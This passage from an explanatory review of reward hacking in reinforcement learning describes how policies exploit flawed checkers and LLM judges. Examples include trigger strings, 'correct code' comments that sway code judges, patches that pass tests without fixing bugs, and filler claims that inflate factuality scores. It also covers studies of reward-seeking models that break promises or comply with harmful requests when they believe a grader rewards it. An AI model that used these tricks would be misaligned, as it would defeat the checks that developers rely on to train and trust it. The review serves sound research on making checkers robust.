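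The same reasoning may explain what happened when the checker rewarded "python" only some of the time. When it did so 50% of the time, neither policy exploited the flaw, and both trained almost as well as with a correct checker, with a slight delay. A wrong output with the trigger earned only 0.5 on average, which was less than ordinary outputs earned once more than half of them were right. At 80%, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. The Qwen model's accuracy first fell, then began to recover after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses the true reward, so it doesn't depend on how often the checker rewards the trigger.

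The checker's error rate before training poorly predicted how well the trained policies would do. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted nearly correct answers and changed it to accept only those on one side of the correct value. This version accepted fewer wrong answers, but the policies trained with it did worse, especially OLMo3-7B, probably because the reward now pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low.

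These patterns appeared again with three random seeds, and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for 250 steps. But the task was still simple arithmetic, and each trigger was a fixed string the team had chosen. The policies that learned to submit "Thought Process:" or a lone "{" collapsed in a similar way, although nobody had planted those flaws.

### Occasional use of a correct checker

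Developers may be able to afford an accurate check, such as a person or a much larger model, for a small share of outputs. Egashira and colleagues tested this arrangement by replacing the flawed checker with the correct one at regular intervals during training.

With the flaws that had made accuracy stall, using the correct checker once every ten steps let training approach the usual result, though it took longer. With the "python" flaw, using it that often only slightly slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the correct checker every second step.

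In most of these runs, the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Because the flawed checker then accepted every output, the policy learned only from the steps scored by the correct checker. A developer who looked only at the flawed checker's reward would see it stay near its maximum throughout and could not tell this outcome from a collapse.

### Auditing a checker before training

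A developer who doesn't know the trigger needs a way to predict the outcome from the checker alone. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, looked for such a way by studying explanations of access decisions. In their task, a small program allows or blocks an agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, has to state the decision and cite the features that caused it.

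There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so another program can work out exactly which features mattered in each case. The program scores an explanation on whether it cites those features and leaves out the others. The team then built flawed versions of this score, each resembling a shortcut a developer might take.

Before any training, they gave each flawed checker pairs of explanations whose true scores they knew. They measured its *selection error*, the share of pairs in which it preferred the worse explanation, with ties counting as half. They also recorded whether each checker was optimistic, meaning it scored explanations too high on average, or pessimistic, meaning it scored them too low.

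| What the checker rewards | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Leaving out no needed feature | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| The exact score, misreading 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
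| The exact score, confusing related features | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| The exact score, with Claude Haiku reading the citations | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The policy started at 0.731. Where a cell has two numbers, they come from two runs. The selection error for Claude Haiku comes from the training cases, while the other selection errors come from a separate set of test explanations.

The third and fourth checkers never penalise an irrelevant feature, so the policy cited more of them. One explanation cited eight features when three decided the case. In the first run with the third checker, the checker's score reached 0.940 on held-out cases while the true score fell to 0.667.

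The checker that looks only at the decision had the worst selection error, but the policy didn't learn a trick from it. Almost every output stated the right decision and earned the full reward, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave no signal. To predict this, a developer also needs a short trial run that shows how often all the outputs in a group get the same reward. Arunkumar and colleagues combined the two measurements in a formula:

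damage ≈ β × s × u,

where damage is the true score lost compared with training on the exact score, *s* is the selection error and *u* is the share of steps that give any signal. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. Optimistic checkers did more damage per unit of selection error because they gave high scores to something the policy could easily produce, whereas pessimistic ones mostly wasted good outputs.

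Claude Haiku was a useful test of the audit. At the start of training, it scored the policy's explanations at 0.884 when their true score was 0.731, and the team informally expected the policy to exploit it. But the audit found a low selection error, and training ended at 0.865, about the same as with the exact score. GRPO compares outputs within a group, so a judge that overscores every output by the same amount does little harm as long as it ranks them correctly. This result comes from one run with one judge.

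The team fitted the formula after the first set of runs had finished, and its constants did not fit runs on other software and hardware. In ten further runs with the third checker, using two different models, the policy always ended below its control, by more than two standard errors in seven cases. But it lost only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. Five planned attempts to find the reason failed. The audit therefore helps predict what kind of problem a checker will cause, but not how large it will be.

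The policy's own ability also matters. Phi-3.5-mini hardly exploited the third checker when it began with a true score of 0.672. When extra preparation raised that starting score to 0.764, with nothing else changed, the loss grew from 0.017 to 0.087. A flaw that does little harm with a weak policy may therefore do more with a stronger one.

### Searching for flaws automatically

The audit could reveal the problem with irrelevant features because some of its test explanations cited too many of them. It would have missed a trick that nobody had thought to include. Fuzzing, an established method of testing software, tests more cases by feeding a program many altered inputs.

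Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied fuzzing to checkers of arithmetic, tool calls and code. For each task, Ray wrote one checker with typical bugs and one strict checker, and gave both the same altered outputs. The buggy arithmetic checker, for example, took the first number it found as the answer, so it accepted an output that mentioned the right number and then gave a different final answer. The buggy checkers accepted 83% of the wrong outputs for arithmetic, 87% for tool calls and 56% for code, while the strict checkers accepted none.

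Ray planted the bugs and designed the inputs to find them, so these percentages don't estimate how common such bugs are. The method is more useful for comparing repairs. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the arithmetic checker's false positive rate from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, but a tighter numerical tolerance then removed the remaining errors. For tool calls, checking the values passed to the tool helped most, cutting the rate from 75% to 37%.

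Ray also ran some of the cases on existing software. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs, all of which mentioned the correct value in a sentence without marking it as the final answer. Whether these are errors depends on how strictly a task requires that marking. A validator called jsonschema accepted none of 80 bad tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them, so the test couldn't show whether it would accept a well-formed call with the wrong contents.

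A simple search through a fixed pool of outputs needed at most two tries to find one that the buggy arithmetic checker wrongly accepted in 94 of 100 trials, and at most four tries in the other six. Ray did not train a language model, so how quickly a policy would find the same bugs is unknown.

Fuzzing also requires a way to determine the right verdict. Ray had a strict checker for each task, but no such program exists for an essay or an open-ended answer. For those, developers can still use inputs with a known verdict, such as blank spaces and reference answers with an added full stop.

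### Does the policy learn to aim at the checker?

A policy that has learned to write "{" may have acquired only a habit, which would stop earning rewards if the developer replaced the judge. A policy could also learn a more general strategy of working out what the checker rewards and doing that. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking policy behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the checker rewards the right thing.

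In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its checker rewards. They further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the checker rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. If the copies' behaviour then differs in line with what each set of documents implied the checker rewards, the model is sensitive to its beliefs about the checker. The researchers didn't state these preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

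They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the checker supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the checker supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
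| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 points. On 14 coding tests where the supposed preferences were about style, such as the type of quotation marks, the later versions also followed the checker more often on average. Preferences attributed to users or developers showed little or no such trend when compared with each other. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the checker's supposed preference was 33 points for the original and 86 for the version that cheated.

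A second result, reported second-hand, suggests the same thing. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly flawed tasks. The model cheated on graded tasks but refused harmful requests elsewhere about as well as the ordinary version. The researchers could get it to comply with such requests by telling it that it would be graded and placing a visible grader in its environment.

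The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the approach of Højmark and colleagues on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is limited evidence because it comes from one person's course project, but the evidence for growth during training also comes from a single o3 run.

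The difference could come from the variety of the training tasks. A trick like "{" works with only some checkers, while working out what a checker rewards can help with all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a simple mathematical model, where more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail, even when it starts very rare.

Testing that prediction on real models requires a way to measure what makes a behaviour spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies how different training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that developers could find and change the pressures that favour misaligned behaviour.

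## Judging code by reading it and by running it

Programs contain text that doesn't affect what they do, such as comments and variable names. A judge that reads a program also sees this text, which can sway its verdict much as the planted words "Certainly" and "python" did.

Suppose a program must return the largest number in a list. The submitted program starts with 0 as the largest number so far and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one. For the list 3, 7, 2 it correctly returns 7, but for −4, −1 it returns 0 instead of −1. A judge asked whether the program is correct should answer no, even if the first line is a comment that reads "correct code".

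### Comments and names

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured how much such text matters. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they chose 200 problems from a beginners' programming contest, took one correct and one wrong submission for each problem, and deleted all the comments. Six judges from 2024 and early 2025 read the problem and one program, reasoned step by step, and answered "correct" or "incorrect". The judges had no reference solution and could not run any code.

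Moon and colleagues then changed the programs in six ways that don't affect their behaviour. Four added comments that called the code correct, said an expert wrote it, said a beginner wrote it, or described a different task. The fifth replaced variable names with strings of 24 random letters, and the sixth added a function that the program never uses. The table shows how often two of the judges accepted the Python programs.

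| Version of the program | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, wrong programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| With the comment "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| With random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
| With comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |

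The comment "correct code" makes these judges accept more programs, both correct and wrong. Averaged over all six judges and five languages, it raised acceptance by 17.0 percentage points for correct programs and 15.5 for wrong ones, so it hardly changes how well the judges tell the two apart. A developer who tested only correct programs would wrongly conclude that the comment makes the judges more accurate.

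The difference between the two acceptance rates is J in the formula for random errors. It fell from 47.8 to 43.2 points for GPT-4o and rose from 44.9 to 48.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In training, however, the policy could write the comment itself. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, a wrong program would receive an average reward of 0.19 without the comment and 0.35 with it, so GRPO would tend to reinforce the comment. Moon and colleagues did not train a policy to test this.

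Comments that describe a different task instead cut GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs by 22 to 27 points in every language. In one example, the judge repeated the false description in its reasoning and used it to justify rejecting a correct program.

Random variable names usually made the judges more lenient, although people find such names harder to follow. In another test on Python, Gemini 2.0 Flash became stricter when the names had one letter and more lenient when they had two or more. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight raised the share of wrong programs that Gemini accepted from 36.5% to 53.4%.

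Deleting comments before the judge sees the program would block four of the six changes. Names and unused code are harder to handle, because a judge may need the original names to follow the program.

### Writing tests without running them

Moon and colleagues also tried a prompt that seems closer to real testing. Gemini 2.0 Flash first read the task and wrote at least three test cases, each with an input and the expected output. In a second call, it used those tests to judge the program.

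| Prompt | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Correct, with "correct code" | Wrong, with "correct code" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the program directly | 79.7% | 36.5% | 88.1% | 48.2% |
| Write test cases first | 63.8% | 30.3% | 71.9% | 37.0% |

The comment still raised both acceptance rates, though by less for wrong programs. Comments describing a different task did less harm than before, but the judge's accuracy on the unchanged programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

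Nobody ran the tests under the second prompt, which told the judge to simulate the program or reason about what it would do. The judge therefore had to predict the output from the same code and comments. Given the list −4, −1, the program would return 0 when run, regardless of the comments. The judge might well write down the correct expected output of −1 and then decide that the program returns −1, because the code looks like a standard way to find a maximum.

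Newer models also make mistakes when they work out what a program will do. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict a program's output on a given input. GPT-5.2 did substantially worse when the researchers altered the inputs or rewrote the programs without changing their meaning.

Dividing the work among several agents doesn't supply the missing evidence either. *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) tested a system in which one agent forms an opinion of a program, a second turns that opinion into a list of claims, and a third checks the claims without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Given two programs, the system had to pick the correct one, and it chose the one with more claims that passed the check. With small Qwen3 models as the agents, it was right on 20.7% of the pairs, while the same models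 asked directly were right on 73.4%.

Most of the system's failures were ties. For about half of the pairs, it checked the same claims about both programs, so the answers couldn't separate them. When Aly and colleagues left those pairs out, accuracy on the rest was still only 36.9%. The method was designed for checking text against retrieved documents, which give the third agent an independent source to consult, but here the agent had only the problem and the program.

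### Do newer judges read code better?

The judges that Moon and colleagues tested are out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated their full experiment on the strongest models of 2026. Related studies suggest that the weakness persists. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that models still rely too heavily on the names in a program, even after the remedies it tried. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) kept the code unchanged and added cues to the judge's prompt. Accuracy rose when the cues favoured the right answer and fell when they favoured the wrong one. In the worst case for a GPT-based judge, a distracting cue cut its accuracy at choosing between two sets of unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%.

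In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) had judges from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic read 517 attempts at contest problems that had not been public before the contest. The judges estimated how likely each attempt was to pass the contest's own tests. Claude had an AUROC of 0.70 and Gemini 0.77, a difference within the margin of error. Guessing would give 0.5.

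The team then took programs that had passed and either inserted a single defect into each or made an edit that didn't change its behaviour. Claude scored 0.84 at telling the defects from the harmless edits, and Gemini scored 0.75. Two judges that look equally good on ordinary submissions can therefore differ in how well they detect bugs, so a developer choosing between them needs both tests.

How well a judge reads code also depends on which model wrote it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) collected programs that had passed a weak set of tests and asked judges to separate the wrong ones from the correct ones without running them. On programs by models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-5.6 had an AUROC of about 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.89. When two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, judged their own and each other's programs, they scored only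 0.59 to 0.64, with no clear difference between the two cases. GPT-5.6 did better on these programs, but still far worse than any judge did on the small models' programs.

The comparison covers one benchmark of short Python tasks, and the two sets of programs differ in other ways besides who wrote them. Still, the result fits a simple explanation, which is that a strong model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain are harder to see. If that holds generally, a judge that reads code well at the start of training may become less reliable as the model being trained improves.

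### What unit tests miss

Running the program removes the influence of comments, but unit tests check only the inputs that somebody chose. If every list in the tests contains a positive number, the faulty maximum function passes.

Suppose a bug affects a share ε of all possible inputs, and the tests use *n* inputs chosen at random. The faulty program then passes with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Inputs affected by the bug | Chance of passing 3 tests | Chance of passing 105 tests |
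|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 97% | 35% |

MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has roughly three tests per task, and MBPP+ raises that to roughly 105 by adding automatically generated tests to the same problems. Real tests are not random, since a good tester deliberately includes awkward cases such as a list of negative numbers, but even many tests can miss a rare bug.

Tests for larger programs have the same weakness. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report from a real software project and asks for a patch to the code. The patch counts as correct if the project's tests pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude models for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the developers' own fix and counted it only if the two behaved differently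 on some input.

Claude Sonnet 4 produced such a patch for 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8% on average over three runs. An earlier version of the audit put Sonnet 4's rate at about 28.5%, which Gupta and Joshi still cite. Rajan lowered the figure after finding that the supposedly wrong patches on three tasks were the genuine fix.

Even the corrected figures may overstate the problem, because a bug can have more than one valid fix. If a patch counts only when it differs from the developers' fix on a case that the bug report describes, the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. Both models also saw part of the developers' fix, which a policy in training would not see. When Sonnet 5.5 did not see it, its rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%. The 49 tasks come from only two projects.

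These rates show how often a model can get a wrong patch accepted when instructed to. Rajan also looked at agents doing the ordinary task. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B had fine-tuned it on records of agents whose patches passed the tests. Of 873 such patches, 169 behaved differently from the genuine fix on a case in the bug report. A model reviewed the differences and judged 60 of these patches, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes. Two other training sets had rates of 5.4% and 2.3%. No person checked the model's labels. One of the wrong fixes set a cookie for every subdomain when the user had chosen a setting meant to prevent that.

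Repairing a benchmark only partly helps. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 hours on repairs before releasing it, and Rajan still found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

### A judge's opinion of a test

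Rajan's attempt to repair the tests lets us compare reading with running directly. A model wrote new tests that were supposed to catch the wrong patches, and a judge read each test and decided whether it would. A useful test must pass on the genuine fix and fail on the wrong patch, so anyone can check the judge's verdict by running the test on both.

Rajan could do this for 61 tests that the judge had approved, and only 31 worked. Of the rest, 14 rejected the genuine fix and 16 accepted both patches. In the cleanest comparison, the judge reported that 7 of 8 tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

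The model that wrote the tests was not reliable either. In a run where Rajan tried each new test on the genuine fix before showing it to the judge, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected that fix. Rajan later kept a test only if it gave the right result on both patches, which produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B.

This kind of comparison isn't possible for a new patch when nobody knows whether it is right. A developer could have a judge read every patch that passes the tests. This has the same trade-off as requiring both a rule and a judge to accept a mathematical answer.

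### Training on weak tests

To see how weak tests affect a policy, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. Five runs used the original MBPP tests for the reward, and five otherwise identical runs used only the extra tests from MBPP+.

The training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On new tasks, which Zhang always scored with the extra tests, the policies trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher. The 90% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.42 to 0.74, so it could easily be zero. The weaker original tests made the policies look better during training but had no measurable effect on how well they did on new tasks.

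This outcome is much milder than the collapses caused by "Thought process:" and "python". The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training, or in 800-step runs with two other small models. Zhang found that the untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, so training had not taught the policy a new trick.

The kind of error probably explains the difference. Answering "Thought process:" can get a reward on any problem, but a program that ignores negative numbers gets one only on tasks whose tests don't include them. Even on those tasks, GRPO gives the wrong program no advantage over a correct one that also passes.

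The extra tests also had faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and could confirm only 47.6% as wrong. Others failed because of mistakes in the extra tests, inputs that the task did not allow, or time limits. A developer who treated every failure as a bug would have counted about twice as many wrong programs as Zhang confirmed.

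About half of the wrongly rewarded programs came from just 18 of the 250 tasks, which makes the weak tests easier to repair. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each task and ran both sets of tests on them. The share of programs for each task that passed only the original tests predicted well where the errors would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

A stronger policy might do more damage. Zhang's models were small and the tasks were short functions. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 5.5 found wrong patches for more than twice as many tasks as Sonnet 4. A policy that learned to recognise what tests usually leave out would have a trick that, like "Thought process:", works on many tasks.

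### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A formal proof covers every input. Nobody could prove in Lean that the faulty function returns the largest number in any list of integers, because the claim is false. But if the person writing the claim uses Lean's natural numbers, which start at 0, the claim becomes true, because no list can contain a negative number. Lean's kernel would accept a valid proof of that claim, even though the function would still be wrong for the list −4, −1.

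*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looked for errors of this kind in five widely used sets of mathematical problems written in Lean. The paper's programs raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the sets, which contain about 10,000 problems in total. For 398 of the warnings, the paper has a machine-checked demonstration of a defect. Neither number gives an error rate, because several versions contain the same problems and many of the warnings are false alarms.

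Some warnings concern Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean. Other defects come from the translation or from the original problem.

| Defect | Example from the audit | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the problem is missing | The problem asks for an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean statement includes only the inequality | Too high |
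| The assumptions contradict each other | Anything follows from a contradiction, so a trivial proof is enough | Too high |
| The statement is false | The original problem swaps two variables | Too low |

The last example concerns the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u = y − 2x, the equation becomes u² − 3x² = 1, and the correct general solution is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The benchmark has x + u√3 on the left instead. For the solution x = 0, y = 1, the correct formula gives 1, which is (2 + √3)⁰. The benchmark's version gives √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3, so no model can prove the statement.

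Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven defects and gave both versions to two models that write proofs. Neither model proved any of the original statements, but one proved three of the corrected statements and the other proved two. Statements that are too weak have the opposite effect and raise scores. The models' pass rates fell when they attempted a version of ProofNet, one of the five sets, in which people had repaired such statements. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that the statements are sound.

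An error in a statement can also make a result look more important than it is. Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, solved a Lean version of problem 124 from a list of Paul Erdős's questions. The Lean statement was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

The software around the kernel can fail too. Versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug that let one command report success when the kernel had not properly checked a proof. At least three published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Updating Lean fixes the bug, but it doesn't show whether a statement has the intended meaning.

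To check the meaning, somebody has to read the statement and compare it with the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models on this task, using 92 problems with known errors or corrections. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. The researchers recommend using models to decide which statements a person should look at first, and leaving the final decision to that person.

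## Judging facts against a reference answer or a source

A judge has to check factual text by comparing it with other text, because a claim about history or biology can't be run like a program. Developers usually ask the judge "Does this answer match the reference?" for short answers and "Does the source support each claim?" for longer texts.

### Swapping the reference answer

If a judge really answers the first question, its verdict should change when the reference does. Suppose the question is who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, and the reference answer is Gianluigi Buffon. If we change the reference to Jens Lehmann, the judge should accept "Jens Lehmann won it" and reject "Gianluigi Buffon won it", even though Buffon did win it.

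*Judging Against the Reference* ran this test on 13 judges from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, with 3,452 questions from four datasets. The researchers used two kinds of false reference: plausible ones written by GPT-5, such as Lehmann, and random ones taken from the answers to other questions in the same dataset. In the random case, Buffon might be replaced by Joyce John II, who never played football. The researchers also wrote one answer to fit each reference. Each judge then marked all four pairings of reference and answer, using a grading prompt that OpenAI had published with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

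The main measure is

gap = accuracy with the original references − accuracy with the swapped references.

The table shows how often six of the judges gave the correct verdict on one dataset, NQ-Open, with random references.

| Judge | Original reference, true answer (accept) | Original reference, false answer (reject) | Swapped reference, true answer (reject) | Swapped reference, false answer (accept) | Gap in points |
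|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.5% | 91.7% | 26.8% | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.4% | 95.7% | 74.1% | 54.3% | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.9% | 98.1% | 88.7% | 50.6% | 28.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7% | 97.8% | 91.8% | 50.3% | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 99.7% | 96.4% | 70.7% | 96.2% | 14.6 |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 97.1% | 92.6% | 98.7% | 2.8 |

GPT-4o accepted only 26.8% of the answers that matched a swapped reference. In one case, both the reference and the answer named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was wrong and the enemy was Shere Khan, so it marked the answer incorrect.

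The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B accepted answers that matched the reference, but it mostly made the opposite mistake of also accepting true answers that contradicted the reference. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it rejected only 24.0% of these contradicting answers. In training, a judge like this would reward answers that don't match the reference, whereas a judge like GPT-4o would withhold reward from answers that match a reference it disagrees with.

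The paper concludes that the problem persists in larger models, and size made no consistent difference. But GPT-5's gap was at most 2.8 points on every dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B had a gap of 7.2 points on NQ-Open, a quarter of the ordinary version's. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step helped less. It reduced the gap on all four datasets when the references were plausible, but increased it on three of them when the references were random.

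Plausible references also resemble the mistakes in real benchmarks more closely, and they produced smaller gaps. With them, GPT-4o's gap was 8.4 to 22.0 points, and GPT-5's was at most 1.3. The study included no judges released in 2026.

### Does the judge prefer its own answer?

To find the cause, the researchers had each judge answer the questions. Where its answer differed from the original reference, they used the judge's answer as the new reference. The gap almost disappeared, so the judges could grade against a changed reference when it matched their own answers. Two other results also suggest that the gap comes from a conflict between the reference and what the judge has learned. The gap was larger when the false reference was a famous person, and smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

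The control has a weakness, because the judges seem to have had no strong view on these questions. The original references conflict with the judges' beliefs here, so if judges always sided with their own answers, they would do badly with those references and the gap would be clearly negative, but it is near zero. One question asks for a word meaning the separation of church and state. The reference was "separationism", GPT-4o had answered "secularism", and a judge might easily accept either. The results therefore fit a narrower explanation, in which judges override a reference mainly when they are confident that it is wrong.

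### When the reference is wrong

A judge is sometimes right to override the reference answer. Some reference answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* are wrong, and a judge that recognised these errors could accept correct answers that a judge following the reference would reject.

Letting a judge override the reference helps overall only if the judge is right more often than the reference when they disagree. If a judge disagrees with 80 of 1,000 references and is right in 30 of those cases while the reference is right in the other 50, overriding would correct the marking of 30 questions and spoil it for 50. Disagreements can be common. GPT-5's own answer differed from the reference on 351 of the 1,000 NQ-Open questions, although the study did not establish which was right. Recent facts are a particular risk, because a judge may confidently reject an answer that became true after the judge's training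 ended.

A judge that overrides the reference answer with its own belief has not answered the question it was asked, even when its mark is right. The benchmark score then measures agreement with the reference on some questions and with the judge on others, and readers can't tell which is which. In training, the policy would learn the judge's mistaken beliefs along with its correct ones. The same habit may explain why judges that solve the task themselves accept empty answers.

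A developer who wants to catch bad references could check in one call whether the answer matches the reference and in another whether the reference looks right, then have a person review any doubtful references. The first call would still need a judge that follows the reference. Even when told to ignore its own knowledge, GPT-4o still had a gap of 22.5 points on NQ-Open, down from 37.3.

### Scoring a text claim by claim

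A biography can be good in many different ways, so a single reference answer is of little use. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a method that many later measures copy. A language model splits the text into short claims that each contain one piece of information, and a judge checks each claim against a source, in this case Wikipedia. The score of a text *y* is

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[the source supports *a*],

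where A is the list of claims in the text, the sum runs over every claim *a* in it, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In other words, it is the share of claims that the source supports. A model's score is the average over all the prompts it doesn't decline to answer.

People who checked biographies by hand scored ChatGPT at 58.3% for factual accuracy and the older InstructGPT at 42.5%. This cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it with a judge that reads a claim and some retrieved passages and answers "True or False?" The judge needs the passages. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's claims from its own knowledge, it gave a score of 82.1%, almost double the human score of 42.5%. With the passages, it gave 47.6%.

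The formula gives every claim the same weight and ignores whatever the text leaves out. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that reports her exclusion from the succession but never explains how she became queen anyway. Here are four imaginary biographies of her:

| Text | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full account of her life with two wrong dates | 20 | 18 | 90% |
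| "Mary was a person. She was a woman. She lived in England." | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| The fact that she was queen, put in ten different ways | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| The full account plus 20 true claims about Tudor ships | 40 | 38 | 95% |

Most readers would want the first text, but it gets the lowest score. A penalty for short texts would catch the second but not the third or fourth.

The human checkers in the original study could partly guard against the fourth text by marking claims as irrelevant. Irrelevant claims counted in the total but not as supported, so they lowered the score. The automated judge is asked only whether the claim is true.

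*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a model can learn these tricks. Fine-tuning Mistral 7B to write biographies full of obvious statements raised its FActScore from 54.0% to 83.0%. A version that learned to repeat itself scored 78.0%. GPT-2, a far weaker model, reached 82.2% with obvious statements.

Their repair filters the claims before the judge sees them. It removes any claim that follows from another, and gives little or no weight to claims that would be true of almost anybody, such as "this person exists". The scores of the two Mistral versions fell to 36.2% and 21.9%, while ordinary biographies kept most of their score, at 49.6%. The basic filter would not remove the claims about Tudor ships, because each one is new and informative, but Jiang and colleagues describe an optional relevance check for that purpose.

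### True claims about something else

The ships matter more once the score becomes a reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trained a model with

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μw,

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F the number that web search results support. The last term is a relevance check, with *w* equal to 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

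Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, examined this method, which they call FactGRPO, and four others. In FactGRPO's released settings λ is 0 and μ is 0.1, so the first term dominates. Adding one more supported claim changes that term by

(T + 1 − F) / ((T + 1)(T + 2)).

This is always positive, because F can't exceed T. Adding a true claim therefore always raises the first term, whatever the claim is about. With the four biographies of Mary I, the first term is 0.86 for the full account, 0.75 for the three vague sentences, 0.91 for the repeated fact and 0.93 for the version with the ships.

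By the same formula, such filler raises the score more when fewer of the answer's other claims are supported. Adding a true claim to a ten-claim answer raises the score by 0.015 if nine of the ten are supported, and by 0.068 if only two are. A policy therefore gains most from changing the subject when it can produce few supported claims about the person in the prompt.

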